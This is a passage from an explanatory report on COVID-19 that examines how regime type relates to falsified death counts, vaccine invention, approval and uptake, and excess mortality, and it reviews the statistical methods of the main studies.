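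### Lies and honest mistakes

Another study combined all three signs, undercount ratios, departures from Benford's law and underdispersion, to try to isolate deliberate manipulation. It covered up to 201 states until the end of 2021, or until January 2022 for underdispersion. The model adjusted for health systems, the state's ability to gather information, and conditions that made a population vulnerable, such as age and chronic disease. The idea was that any remaining link between democracy and the three signs would reflect what governments chose to report.

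Countries that scored 0.1 higher on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index had undercount ratios 5.8 percent lower on average (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 9.5 percent). A difference of 0.6, roughly the gap between a firm autocracy and a solid democracy, corresponds to a ratio about 30 percent lower (1 − 0.942⁶), for example 2.8 instead of 4.0. More democratic countries also had fewer anomalies in their daily figures. The undercounting result held with four estimates of excess mortality and four measures of democracy, and after adjustment for wars, disasters and island status.

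The effect is moderate. Democracy accounted for about 12 percent of the variation that the model explained, compared with 31 percent for health systems and 28 percent for the population's vulnerability. The model also counts any weakness in capacity that its measures miss as a sign of manipulation. If autocracies have worse registry offices than those measures suggest, some of the apparent manipulation will be incompetence. The researcher called the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

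Autocracies probably falsified their counts more on average, so studies that rely on official deaths will make them look more successful than they were. That average is little help in explaining why any one country's count was wrong. A government that ordered hospitals to write "pneumonia" can have the same undercount ratio as one that had no tests. Even clear signs of tampering do not show who was responsible, since local officials may have deceived the national government as well as the public.

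Proving that a government hid deaths deliberately requires instructions, witnesses or internal records. The hacked database in Belarus is the closest to such proof. It shows that the state had registered tens of thousands of extra deaths while the health ministry reported a few thousand from COVID-19 and the government withheld the total number of deaths. Nobody has produced comparable evidence against India's national government.

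## Vaccines: invention, approval and uptake

A country's success at inventing vaccines was a poor guide to how carefully it approved them or how many people took them. Russia was the first country to register a COVID-19 vaccine for the public, on 11 August 2020. The vaccine worked well, but in polls early the next year most Russians said they did not want it. The United States helped invent better-tested vaccines, but many Americans refused them and died of COVID-19. China vaccinated nearly nine in ten of its people, with less effective vaccines than the American ones.

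### Invention

At first, democracies and autocracies developed vaccines at about the same pace. On 16 March 2020, nine weeks after Zhang Yongzhen's team published the virus's genome, the American company Moderna injected its first volunteer and a Chinese team began a trial in Wuhan.

Developers chose different technologies. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for the virus's spike protein. The body's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognize it. A viral-vector vaccine delivers the same instructions inside a harmless virus. China's main producers, Sinopharm and Sinovac, made "inactivated" vaccines, using the decades-old method of growing the coronavirus and killing it with chemicals. Cuba's state laboratories made vaccines from a piece of the spike protein.

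| Vaccine | Country | Type | Efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 | First detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioNTech–Pfizer | Germany, US | mRNA | 95% | December 2020 |
| Moderna | US | mRNA | 94% | December 2020 |
| Oxford–AstraZeneca | UK | Viral vector | 70% | December 2020 |
| Sputnik V | Russia | Viral vector | 92% | February 2021 |
| Sinopharm (Beijing) | China | Inactivated | 78% | May 2021 |
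| CoronaVac (Sinovac) | China | Inactivated | 51% in Brazil, 84% in Turkey | April and July 2021 |
| Abdala | Cuba | Protein | 92% | 2022 |

Efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine reduces the risk of disease in a trial. Sputnik V's trial randomly assigned 16,501 adults in Moscow to the vaccine and 5,476 to a placebo, according to ChemistryViews' *Preliminary Phase 3 Trial Results of the Russian COVID-19 Vaccine Sputnik V*. In the first analysis, 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people (0.11 percent) fell ill, compared with 62 of 4,902 in the placebo group (1.26 percent), which gives an efficacy of 91.6 percent.

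The vaccine trials are only roughly comparable because they enrolled different people, ran at different times, and defined a case differently. CoronaVac's trial in Brazil, for example, enrolled health workers, who were heavily exposed, and counted very mild illnesses as cases. China had to test its vaccines abroad because it had too few infections at home.

Some vaccine trial results were also much harder for outsiders to check than others. The Gamaleya institute, which developed Sputnik V, did not release its raw data to researchers who had found inconsistencies in its published figures. Hungarian health records later showed that the vaccine gave strong protection against death, so the doubts are more about the trial data than the vaccine itself. Cuba announced the result for its Abdala vaccine in June 2021 but did not publish a full account of the trial until more than a year later.

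### How Operation Warp Speed worked

A vaccine company normally waits for the results of one trial before paying for a larger one, and expands production late, because it loses most of the money if the vaccine fails. Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced on 15 May 2020, moved much of that risk to taxpayers. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that the program had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Companies combined or overlapped the phases of their trials and began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The government also ordered doses in advance, gave vaccine contracts priority over suppliers' other orders, and sent army engineers to oversee factory expansions.

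The program backed six vaccines of three types so that it could still succeed if one technology failed. If each vaccine had a 40 percent chance of succeeding in time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95 percent. But vaccines of the same type tend to fail for the same reasons, so the mix of types mattered as well as the number of vaccines. Only three of the six had US authorization by the end of 2021.

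Pfizer took no development money from Operation Warp Speed. The program agreed to buy its first 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, but only if regulators authorized the vaccine. Pfizer's partner BioNTech had a German government grant of up to €375 million. Warp Speed therefore supported the first American vaccine mainly by guaranteeing a buyer. The program was less successful at production. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they had contracted to deliver by the end of March.

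### Approval

President Vladimir Putin announced Sputnik V's registration on television before anyone had published data on its safety or efficacy, according to Science News' *Here’s what we know about Russia’s unverified coronavirus vaccine*. The first published trials covered 76 volunteers. The health ministry relied on their immune responses, although nobody yet knew what level of response protected people, according to BioCentury's *After speedy approval on immunogenicity data, Russia readies Phase III study* (2020). "This is really a gamble," the Russian virologist Chumakov said in a report carried by the Pulitzer Center. WHO had urged Russia to complete all the usual stages of testing, The Moscow Times reported.

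Russia's gamble on an unproven vaccine paid off, but it could easily have failed. An mRNA vaccine from the German company CureVac also produced antibodies in early trials, then proved only 48 percent effective in a large one. Russia gained little time from the gamble, since Moscow's public vaccination clinics opened on 5 December 2020, three days before Britain's. China took a similar risk when it began giving unproven vaccines to selected workers in July 2020, though it waited until 31 December to approve one for the general public.

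The American, British and European regulators all waited for results from large trials. Britain authorized the BioNTech–Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, after reviewing the data in batches as they arrived. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed on 11 December, after outside experts debated the evidence at a public meeting. The EU approved the vaccine on 21 December through a somewhat slower procedure that granted a conditional license instead of a temporary emergency authorization.

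Politicians in democracies also wanted a quick decision. President Trump had hoped for a vaccine before the election of 3 November, and the White House objected when the FDA asked companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. The agency published the requirement anyway in October. Nobody in Russia's health ministry is known to have resisted Putin in this way. The difference between regime types is clearer in the approval of vaccines than in their invention.

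### Uptake

Many Russians refused the vaccine even though it was effective. Many of them told pollsters that they feared side effects or thought the testing was incomplete, so the damage early registration did to public trust may have outweighed the time it saved. State media had also spent months casting doubt on Western vaccines, which may have made people suspicious of all vaccines. From June 2021, regional governments required many service workers to get vaccinated, and a trade in fake certificates developed. In October, Moscow's mayor said only about a third of older residents had been vaccinated and ordered unvaccinated people over 60 to stay home for four months. By the end of the year, fewer than half of all Russians had completed a course of vaccination.

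*Estimating the impact of vaccination on reducing COVID-19 burden* (Sah, Vilches and colleagues, 2022) reports that 69.7 percent of eligible people in the United States had completed a course of vaccination by 31 March 2022. Coverage was nearly 90 percent among Americans over 65, whereas in China the oldest people were the least protected. Voter records from Florida and Ohio suggest that vaccine refusal in the United States followed party lines.

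Coverage varied as much within regime types as between them. Portugal and Chile, both democracies, had fully vaccinated more than 80 percent of their people by the end of 2021, as had Singapore, Cuba and the United Arab Emirates. Bulgaria, a democracy with access to the EU's joint orders, had fully vaccinated fewer than 30 percent. Democracies also pressured people to get vaccinated. When France announced in July 2021 that people would need a health pass to enter cafés, more than 900,000 people booked a vaccination within a day.

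### Sinovac and BioNTech in Hong Kong

Hong Kong let residents choose between CoronaVac and the BioNTech vaccine, so it was one of the few places where researchers could compare the two during the same outbreak. In *Effectiveness of BNT162b2 and CoronaVac vaccinations against mortality and severe complications*, Yan, Wan and colleagues (2022) used health records from January to March 2022, when Omicron was spreading. They matched 7,656 people who died within 28 days of infection with 75,857 other patients of the same sex and similar age and health. They did the same for 1,365 people who needed intensive care or help with breathing. If vaccination is much rarer among those who died than among the matched patients, the vaccine probably prevented deaths.

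| Age | Outcome | CoronaVac, two doses | BioNTech, two doses | CoronaVac, three doses | BioNTech, three doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and over | Death | 74.8% | 90.7% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| 65 and over | Severe complications | 58.9% | 82.1% | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| 51–64 | Death | 80.7% | 87.6% | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| 51–64 | Severe complications | 67.1% | 83.0% | 87.6% | 94.3% |
| 18–50 | Death | 82.7% | 86.6% | 93.1% | 86.6% |
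| 18–50 | Severe complications | 77.8% | 78.3% | 87.8% | 75.5% |

Among people over 65, those with two doses of CoronaVac had 25.2 percent of an unvaccinated person's risk of death, about 2.7 times the 9.3 percent for those with two BioNTech doses. A third dose nearly closed the gap. The figures for younger adults are too uncertain to rank the vaccines, because few people of that age died.

Unvaccinated people may have been frailer in ways the records missed, which would make both vaccines look more effective than they were. Yan and colleagues did adjust for dementia, which was almost three times as common among those who died as among the matched patients. Most third doses were also recent. *Waning effectiveness against COVID-19-related hospitalization, severe complications, and mortality* followed Hong Kong's residents until August 2022 and found that, seven to eight months after a second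 dose, protection against death was similar for BioNTech (74 percent) and CoronaVac (77 percent), but protection against hospitalization had fallen below 50 percent for both.

In Yan and colleagues' study, 68 percent of the people over 65 who died were unvaccinated and another 21 percent had received only one dose. China's refusal of foreign vaccines therefore probably caused fewer deaths than its failure to give older people three doses of its own vaccines.

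### Exports and hoarding

The United States and Britain exported almost no doses in early 2021, while Canada ordered enough for several times its population. The EU exported 77 million doses by late March, though Italy blocked a shipment to Australia. India, which V-Dem classifies as an electoral autocracy, was a major supplier until its Delta wave, when it stopped most exports for months. China exported more than a billion doses by the end of 2021, most of them sold rather than donated. It could spare them partly because it had little COVID-19 at home. Russia promised more doses than it could make, and Argentina complained in July 2021 that second doses of Sputnik V had not arrived.

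The vaccine-sharing program COVAX aimed to cover 20 percent of the population of poorer countries by the end of 2021. It fell short because rich countries had bought up much of the supply, companies broke delivery contracts, and some doses arrived close to their expiry dates. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimate that meeting COVAX's target would have prevented another 156,900 deaths, and that meeting WHO's target of 40 percent coverage in every country would have prevented 599,300. The rich democracies bear much of the responsibility for this shortfall. Their voters expected to be vaccinated before people in poorer countries, who had no vote in those elections.

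### How many deaths did vaccines prevent?

Watson and colleagues modelled transmission in 185 countries and territories, fitted the model to the deaths that occurred, and ran it again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year based on official death counts, and 19.8 million based on excess mortality. Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024* reports that in 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues at Stanford University estimated only 2.5 million for all of 2020 to 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. About 90 percent of those saved were 60 or older, according to The Washington Times (2025).

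Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how deadly infection was and how well vaccines worked. In simplified form:

deaths prevented = people vaccinated × share who would catch the virus × risk of death if infected × vaccine effectiveness

If 100 million people are vaccinated and half of them would otherwise have caught the virus, a vaccine that is 90 percent effective prevents 900,000 deaths, assuming the virus kills 2 percent of those infected. If the virus kills 1 percent and the vaccine is 60 percent effective, vaccination prevents 300,000 deaths.

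Watson and colleagues also assumed that governments and the public would have behaved the same way without vaccines. But many people would have stayed home as deaths rose, and governments would have kept restrictions for longer. Their estimate of lives saved is therefore probably too high, although it leaves out the benefit of lifting restrictions sooner.

Both models assume that vaccines save lives and then calculate how many, as a July 2025 article in UnHerd objected, but trials and hospital records had measured the protection separately. Another group of researchers used differences in the timing of countries' vaccination campaigns to estimate the effect on deaths from all causes. They estimated that vaccination prevented 2.4 million deaths in 141 countries in the first eight months, and would have prevented 3.03 million if countries had shared doses equally, according to CIDRAP's *Global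 COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months*. Since most vaccination came later, Ioannidis's figure for four years looks too low.

The vaccines were worth several times their cost on any of these estimates. Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026), in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, estimate that developing and delivering them cost $79.4 billion and returned $60 to $809 per dollar. They used Watson and colleagues' higher estimate, which is roughly eight times Ioannidis's. Dividing their lowest return by eight still leaves more than $7 per dollar.

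### Democracy, wealth or earlier research?

Democracies produced the most effective vaccines, with the best evidence behind them, but democracy may not be the main reason. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had worked out how to keep mRNA from provoking a harmful immune reaction, and American government scientists had learned to stabilize the spike protein while studying MERS. Moderna and BioNTech had each spent about a decade on mRNA before the pandemic. Wealth and a drug industry were not enough, since Japan and France had both but produced no vaccine of their own in time for the first campaigns. Cuba, a poor autocracy under American sanctions, succeeded because it had been investing in biotechnology since the 1980s.

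Free societies may still have helped indirectly. Karikó left communist Hungary for the United States, where investors could spend years funding a technology that had never produced a licensed product. But there are too few successful inventors to separate the effect of democracy from that of money and accumulated knowledge. The case for democratic institutions is stronger on approval, where independent regulators and public data made it possible to know which vaccines worked.

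The American lead also depended on continued public support. In August 2025, during Trump's second term, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ended nearly $500 million in federal funding for mRNA vaccine research, saying that such vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections. Madad, in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, called the decision a dangerous reversal. Early in 2026 the FDA at first refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine. That June, the agency's scientists pointed out weaknesses in the data (Alvarado 2026, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*), but its advisory panel then unanimously supported the vaccine. A federal court has blocked some of Kennedy's other changes to vaccine policy, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*.

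## The mortality studies: did democracies lose fewer lives?

A year after the virus took hold in each country, democracies had reported about 42 more COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people than non-democracies, a rate 3.7 times as high, according to Cassan and Van Steenvoort's *Political regime and COVID 19 death rate* (2021). Researchers have since disagreed about whether this difference was real and whether democracy caused it. Most studies use regression, which estimates how much death rates differ between more and less democratic countries that are alike in other measured ways, such as the age of their populations. The results depend heavily on which deaths researchers count and what they adjust for.

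### Did democracy cause more deaths?

Narita and Sudo (2021), in *The Curse of Democracy*, made the strongest claim, that democracy itself caused more COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Across 142 countries, each additional standard deviation on V-Dem's 2019 Electoral Democracy Index was associated with 249 more official deaths per million people. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between Mozambique and Mexico, or between Mexico and Denmark. China and the United States are about three apart.

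That correlation could come from confounders, so Narita and Sudo used instrumental variables. Suppose researchers want to know whether a training course raises wages. People who sign up may be more ambitious than others, so comparing the two groups would mislead. But if a lottery hands out free places, researchers can use it as an instrument, because winning affects wages only by getting more people into the course. If winners are 50 percentage points more likely to attend and earn $500 more on average, the course raises the wages of people who attend because they won by an average of $500 ÷ 0.5 = $1,000.

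For democracy, the instrument has to be something that made some countries more democratic than others but has no other connection with COVID-19 deaths. The calculation has two stages:

- democracy = a₁ + b₁ × instrument + error
- deaths = a₂ + b₂ × democracy as predicted by the first stage + error

The second stage uses only the part of democracy that the instrument predicts, and b₂ is the estimated effect. Narita and Sudo borrowed five instruments from earlier research on economic growth, most of them connected with European colonization:

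| Instrument | Why it might predict democracy today | Countries | Extra deaths per million | Strength (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death rates of early European settlers | Europeans settled where they survived, and built institutions that protected liberties | 77 | 350 | 13.1 |
| Population density in the 1500s | Europeans settled in thinly populated places and exploited crowded ones | 89 | 349 | 27.0 |
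| British legal system | Legal traditions protect civil liberties differently | 93 | 298 | 12.2 |
| Share of people speaking English or another major Western European language | Western European influence spread democratic ideas | 136 | 438 | 4.7 |
| Crops and minerals | Some crops favored slavery, others independent farmers | 142 | 279 | 6.6 |

The middle estimate is about 350 extra deaths per million for each standard deviation increase in democracy. That is more than the average country's official toll for 2020, which was 297 per million.

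The method works only if the instrument predicts democracy well. The F statistic measures this, and by a common rule of thumb it should be at least 10. The language and crop instruments are below 10 in these basic versions, although most of the estimates pass a stricter test designed for weak instruments.

The instrument must also affect deaths only through democracy, which no statistical test can establish. European settlement also shaped countries' wealth, their travel links with Europe and their ability to register deaths, all of which could raise the official toll. Narita and Sudo concede that "none of these IVs are ideal", but argue that the five can be checked against one another because their errors probably point in different directions. In their example, a history of disease might reduce economic growth, while a dense population might increase it. For COVID-19 deaths, the errors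 seem more likely to point the same way, since most of the instruments partly measure European influence. Adjusting for age, climate, population density and diabetes hardly changed the results, but the adjustment did not account for travel or the quality of death records.

Their calculations also weight countries by economic size, which gives the United States about a quarter of the total weight in the full dataset. However, the results were similar without weights and without the United States and China.

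False death counts are a more serious problem. If democracy makes governments count more honestly, it raises *reported* deaths, and even a perfect instrument would not remove that bias. Narita and Sudo tried excess mortality instead, but had data for only 18 to 53 countries, depending on the instrument. Their estimates ranged from 889 fewer deaths per million to 17,631 more. The second figure would mean that a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy caused the deaths of nearly 2 percent of the population. They rightly called these results too imprecise to support a conclusion.

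They also looked for what might explain the extra deaths. At their tenth confirmed case, more democratic countries had weaker and narrower restrictions, but they had not been slower to introduce a first measure. In one calculation, the weaker restrictions accounted for 254 of 363 extra deaths per million, but the margin of error was so wide that the true number could be zero.

### Efficient, biased or simply different?

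Cassan and Van Steenvoort set out three possible explanations for the low official tolls of autocracies, all of which could be true at once. Autocracies may have been *efficient*, controlling the virus better through stricter policies. They may have been *biasing* their data by hiding deaths. Or they may have been *simply different*, with younger populations that were less likely to die and fewer tests to identify deaths.

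To separate these explanations, the researchers followed 137 countries for 352 days, starting when each reached 0.4 cases per 100,000 people. They ran the same regression three times, first without adjusting for countries' characteristics, then adjusting for income, hospital beds, age, air pollution, geography and similar factors, and finally adding the stringency index from 15 days earlier. If the difference between regimes disappeared in the second regression, countries' characteristics explained it. If it disappeared only in the third, autocracies had responded efficiently. Any difference that remained would suggest false data.

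An early draft by Cassan and Van Steenvoort, from January 2021, covered only the first 50 days. Democracies had reported about seven times as many deaths per person by then, but the difference disappeared in the second version, where it was explained mainly by geography and by factors such as age that made people more likely to die. The researchers concluded in the draft that autocracies were simply different. For the published article, they had a full year of data and found a second divergence, which began about eight months into the pandemic and could not be explained by the same factors. Adding the stringency index made almost no difference in either period, so they found little support for efficiency as an explanation and attributed the later divergence to manipulation.

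The efficiency test is weaker than it sounds, because the stringency index also rises in response to outbreaks and does not measure enforcement. The 15-day lag is also short, since the median time from infection to death was about 23 days.

The article estimates that manipulation hid about 400,000 deaths, or 13 percent of the world's total, in the first year. It gets this figure from the following formula:

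corrected deaths = reported deaths × [1 + β × (10 − Polity score)]

Polity is an index of regime type that runs from −10 to 10, and β is the regression's estimate of how much reported deaths rise with each point. If β were 0.03, a country that scored −7 would have had 51 percent more deaths than it reported. But the formula also adds deaths to every democracy that scores below 10. The United States scored 5 and had the highest official toll in the world, so it probably contributes more to the 400,000 than any autocracy does. China scored −7 but contributes almost nothing because it reported so few deaths. The figure is better read as a rough measure of the unexplained difference than as a count of hidden deaths. Cassan and Van Steenvoort say that their results do not prove manipulation.

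Annaka (2021), in *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases*, tested the data explanation more directly with an index of government openness. The index is based on how much economic and social information is missing from a World Bank database, on the theory that secretive governments report less. In 108 countries, openness correlated more closely with official deaths up to 12 December 2020 (0.65) than either of two democracy scores did (0.38 and 0.48). After adjustment for other factors, openness still predicted deaths but regime type did not. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of openness was associated with about 36 percent more reported deaths.

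This fits the forensic tests of daily figures, which also pointed to false data in some autocracies. However, the latest openness scores were from 2010, and missing economic data can mean that a government lacked statisticians. Annaka adjusted for government effectiveness to reduce this problem. He also found that adjusting for the share of people over 65 could remove the link between democracy and deaths, even without the openness index. His results are therefore consistent with both biased reporting and real differences between countries.

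### From official deaths to excess deaths

Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, applied one regression to official deaths, excess deaths and the mortality gap between them. They used monthly data from March 2020 to December 2021. For country *i* in month *t*, the equation is:

deathsᵢₜ = β₁(liberal democracy)ᵢₜ + β₂(reported cases)ᵢₜ + β₃(median age)ᵢₜ + β₄(percent fully vaccinated)ᵢₜ + β₅(log income per person)ᵢₜ + β₆(stringency)ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₇(government effectiveness)ᵢ + εᵢₜ

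The equation also includes a separate term for each period in each hemisphere, to absorb seasonal changes such as the near disappearance of influenza. Liberal democracy is V-Dem's score from 0 to 1, so β₁ is the difference in monthly deaths per 100,000 people between the two ends of the scale. These are its values, with approximate 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors:

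| Outcome | 93 countries with reported deaths from all causes | 158 countries, including modeled deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Official COVID-19 deaths | +4.5 (−0.3 to 9.2) | +3.6 (0.9 to 6.4) |
| Excess deaths | −10.7 (−21.4 to 0.1) | −5.3 (−12.0 to 1.5) |
| Mortality gap | −15.1 (−24.3 to −5.9) | −8.9 (−14.5 to −3.2) |

Among the 93 countries with better records, the more democratic ones had more official deaths but fewer excess deaths. The coefficient for the gap between the two is about −15.1, which is the coefficient for excess deaths (−10.7) minus the one for official deaths (4.5), allowing for rounding. The result for the gap is by far the most certain. The results for official and excess deaths are significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent, and in the larger sample the result for excess deaths could easily be due to chance.

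The raw averages suggest a nonlinear relationship. Official death rates rose with democracy up to a score of about 0.6 and then leveled off. Both official and excess deaths were much lower in the most democratic countries than in those near the middle of the scale, so comparing democracies only with autocracies can miss the poor record of many countries in between.

Neumayer and Plümper also removed countries one at a time to see which ones most strengthened the link between autocracy and a large gap. Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Serbia stood out. That is a reason to examine those countries' figures, though the researchers say Belarus is the only country they can identify as definitely guilty.

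A later study found a clearer democratic advantage. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) examined excess deaths in 80 countries in 2020, before vaccines could affect the results. It adjusted for income, health spending, globalization, temperature, age and obesity. Each extra point on the Economist Intelligence Unit's 10-point democracy index was associated with 222 fewer excess deaths per million people. That is about 420 fewer deaths per million for each standard deviation (1.89 points), a somewhat larger difference than the 350 *extra* official deaths that Narita and Sudo found for the same year.

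Only 10 of the 80 countries were authoritarian, because few autocracies publish the necessary records. The sample therefore mostly compares better and worse democracies. Its highest excess death rate, 3,377 per million, was in Armenia, where a war that autumn killed thousands of soldiers.

### What counts as democracy?

The choice of index affects these results because some indices measure good government as well as free elections. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index averages five scores, including one for how well the government functions and one for political culture, which covers public support for democracy. A country where officials are competent and people trust the system will probably handle an epidemic better, whether or not elections are the reason.

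Martín-Martín and colleagues also ran the regression separately for each of the five scores:

- Political culture: 327 fewer excess deaths per million for each point
- Functioning of government: 203 fewer
- Civil liberties: 149 fewer
- Elections and pluralism: 76 fewer
- Political participation: 91 fewer, but not statistically significant

Elections are the core of most definitions of democracy, but their link with deaths is less than a quarter as strong as that of political culture. Some of that gap arises because countries vary more in their election scores. Even so, a typical difference in election scores corresponds to about 230 deaths per million, compared with about 650 for political culture. The scores also come from the 2020 index, so a government's conduct during the pandemic could have influenced them.

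*Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19* (Brown, Dattilo and Rockey, 2025) compared democracy with many rival explanations at once. It had dozens of possible factors and only 162 countries, too few for an ordinary regression to handle reliably, so it used Bayesian model averaging. This method considers different combinations of factors and gives more weight to those that explain the data well without being too complicated. One version had 45 factors, which allow about 35 trillion combinations, so a computer samples them. A factor's "inclusion probability" is the total weight of all the combinations that contain it. If three combinations had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and age appeared in the first and third, its inclusion probability would be 0.7.

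The first analysis included only factors that change slowly. Median age had an inclusion probability of 0.97, the rule of law just under 0.5, and accountability, the factor closest to democracy, 0.21, which is what chance would produce. When the researchers added continents, health systems and economic conditions, the inclusion probability for the rule of law rose to nearly 1. Each extra point on the rule-of-law scale was associated with about 60 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2020. Adding governments' COVID-19 policies hardly changed this result, so Brown and colleagues suspect that how well a government carried out its policies mattered more than which ones it chose.

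This is evidence that honest and predictable institutions matter, but it does not show that democracy is irrelevant. Countries with accountable governments also tend to have a strong rule of law, and when two factors overlap this much, the method may attribute most of the effect to one of them. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index includes the rule of law, so researchers who use it can mistake a benefit of the rule of law for a benefit of democracy. The two can exist separately, as in Singapore, which has a strong rule of law without free elections.

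Oddly, countries that outside assessors had rated as better prepared for epidemics had more excess deaths, even after adjustment for age and other factors. Brown and colleagues suggest that countries at greater risk had prepared more. Errors in the death estimates for poor countries might also contribute to the result.

### Adjusting for the wrong things

A study should adjust for confounders, but adjusting for the effects of democracy can mislead. If democracy leads to better hospitals, and better hospitals save lives, a regression that compares only countries with equally good hospitals will miss that benefit. Cassan and Van Steenvoort make this point about their own study. Income and health care were fixed when the pandemic began, but over decades they partly result from a country's form of government.

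Which variables to adjust for depends on the question. To judge how governments handled the emergency, it makes sense to hold hospitals and income constant, since no government could change them much in 2020. To judge the total effect of living under a democracy, researchers should not adjust for them. Age is similar, because if democracies help people live longer, they will also have more people whom the virus is likely to kill. Vaccination and stringency, by contrast, are part of the response itself, so adjusting for them removes some of what governments did well or badly.

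Reported cases are the most troublesome control. Annaka uses them, as do Neumayer and Plümper. A government that keeps the virus out has few cases and few deaths, but a regression that compares countries with equal numbers of cases does not measure this success. Weak testing adds another error. Suppose two countries of equal size each have 100,000 infections and 500 deaths, but one detects 50,000 infections and the other only 10,000. The first has one death per 100 known cases and the second has one per 20, so the second looks five times as deadly although the epidemics were identical.

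If autocracies tested less, their adjusted excess mortality would look worse than it really was. Some of the democratic advantage that Neumayer and Plümper found may come from this error. Their adjustment for government effectiveness probably reduces the error, but effectiveness is only a rough stand-in for testing. The unadjusted averages are some reassurance, because the most democratic countries had low excess mortality there too.

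### When a model supplies the deaths

Neumayer and Plümper point out that WHO's model for countries without complete death records uses official COVID-19 deaths as one of its inputs. If a government hides half its COVID-19 deaths and publishes no other mortality data, the model will predict too few deaths overall. The mortality gap will then look too small, and the government will appear more honest and more successful than it was.

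This circularity may be one reason why adding the other 65 countries shrinks the democracy coefficient by about half for excess deaths and by about 40 percent for the gap. Those countries are also poorer on average and may really have had a different relationship between democracy and deaths, which could also explain the change. Neumayer and Plümper give Turkey as an example of a country whose excess deaths the model probably underestimates.

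A model could also create the opposite error if it used democracy scores, or something closely related to them, to predict missing death counts. A researcher who then compared democracy with those predictions would partly rediscover the model's assumption. Adding countries with modeled deaths therefore makes a sample look more representative but may not add much independent evidence.

The main global estimates also disagree. Brown and colleagues found that WHO's figures for 2020 had a correlation of 0.85 with estimates from *The Economist* but only 0.64 with those of another research group. WHO's figures were generally lower than both. Researchers who rely on actual records avoid this uncertainty, but they leave out much of Africa and Asia, including China and India.

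### How large is the difference?

The studies differ in so many ways that their results cannot simply be averaged:

| Study | Deaths | Period | Countries | Link between democracy and deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narita and Sudo | Official | 2020 | 77 to 142 | More deaths |
| Cassan and Van Steenvoort | Official | First year | 137 | None at first, then more reported deaths |
| Annaka | Official | To December 2020 | 108 | None after adjustment |
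| Neumayer and Plümper | Excess | March 2020 to December 2021 | 93 or 158 | Fewer deaths, but uncertain |
| Martín-Martín and colleagues | Excess | 2020 | 80 | Fewer deaths |
| Brown and colleagues | Excess, partly modeled | 2020 | 162 | No clear link with accountability; fewer deaths with rule of law |

Neumayer and Plümper's result from 93 countries implies that, over 22 months, a democracy would have about 140 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people than a country scoring 0.6 lower on the Liberal Democracy Index (10.7 × 0.6 × 22), which is roughly the gap between a solid democracy and a firm autocracy. Their result from 158 countries implies about 70 fewer. Boyd and colleagues put the average country's age-adjusted excess at 162 per 100,000 for 2020 and 2021. An advantage of 140 would be almost as large as that, which makes the lower figure more believable. But its confidence interval runs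 from about 160 fewer deaths to 20 more.

Geography adds to the doubt. The 2026 preprint suggests that democracy had a much stronger link with lower excess mortality on islands than elsewhere. If so, a global average describes neither islands nor other countries well.

The data behind all of these results also stop by the end of 2021, and most stop a year earlier. They leave out the wave that followed the end of China's zero-COVID policy and the Omicron deaths in Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand. Adding China's later deaths would make its record much worse but would barely change the results of a regression in which it is one of more than 100 countries.

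The lower official death rates in autocracies are therefore poor evidence that autocracies saved more lives. Differences in population age explain much of the advantage, and less honest or less complete counting probably explains much of the rest. The best-supported finding is that autocracies had a larger gap between excess and official deaths. It appears with several democracy indices and fits the forensic evidence, although, as Knutsen and Kolvani point out, accurate counting requires state capacity as well as honesty. Democracies probably had somewhat lower excess mortality on average through 2021, but the difference may have been close to zero, and good institutions may explain it better than elections do.

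## State capacity, trust and past epidemics as rival explanations

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in March 2020 that how well countries coped would depend on state capacity and, above all, trust in government, rather than on regime type (Democracy Digest, *Democratic adaptability vs autocratic ruthlessness*). He expected some autocracies to do very well and others to fail disastrously, and democracies to vary too, though probably less. The historian Julia Adeney Thomas made a similar case for trust, equality and competence the same month in *The Blame Game* (2020).

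A few months later, Fukuyama's *The Geopolitics of Covid* added leadership as a third factor. He took capacity to mean a qualified and well-funded public health bureaucracy. Trust mattered because people accept a hard quarantine only if they think their government is competent and legitimate. His best example was South Korea, where the government left the response to Jeong Eun-kyeong, a health official who became one of the most trusted people in the country.

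These judgments covered the first months of the pandemic, and Fukuyama counted Vietnam as a success before the Delta variant arrived. His argument also allows regime type a larger role than his conclusion suggests. If outcomes vary less among democracies, as he expects, democracies are better at avoiding the worst results, which matters a great deal in a catastrophe. That expectation looks doubtful, since two democracies, Peru and New Zealand, had among the highest and lowest excess death rates in the world. Leadership also depends partly on regime type, because a country's institutions determine who can overrule or remove a leader who denies the danger.

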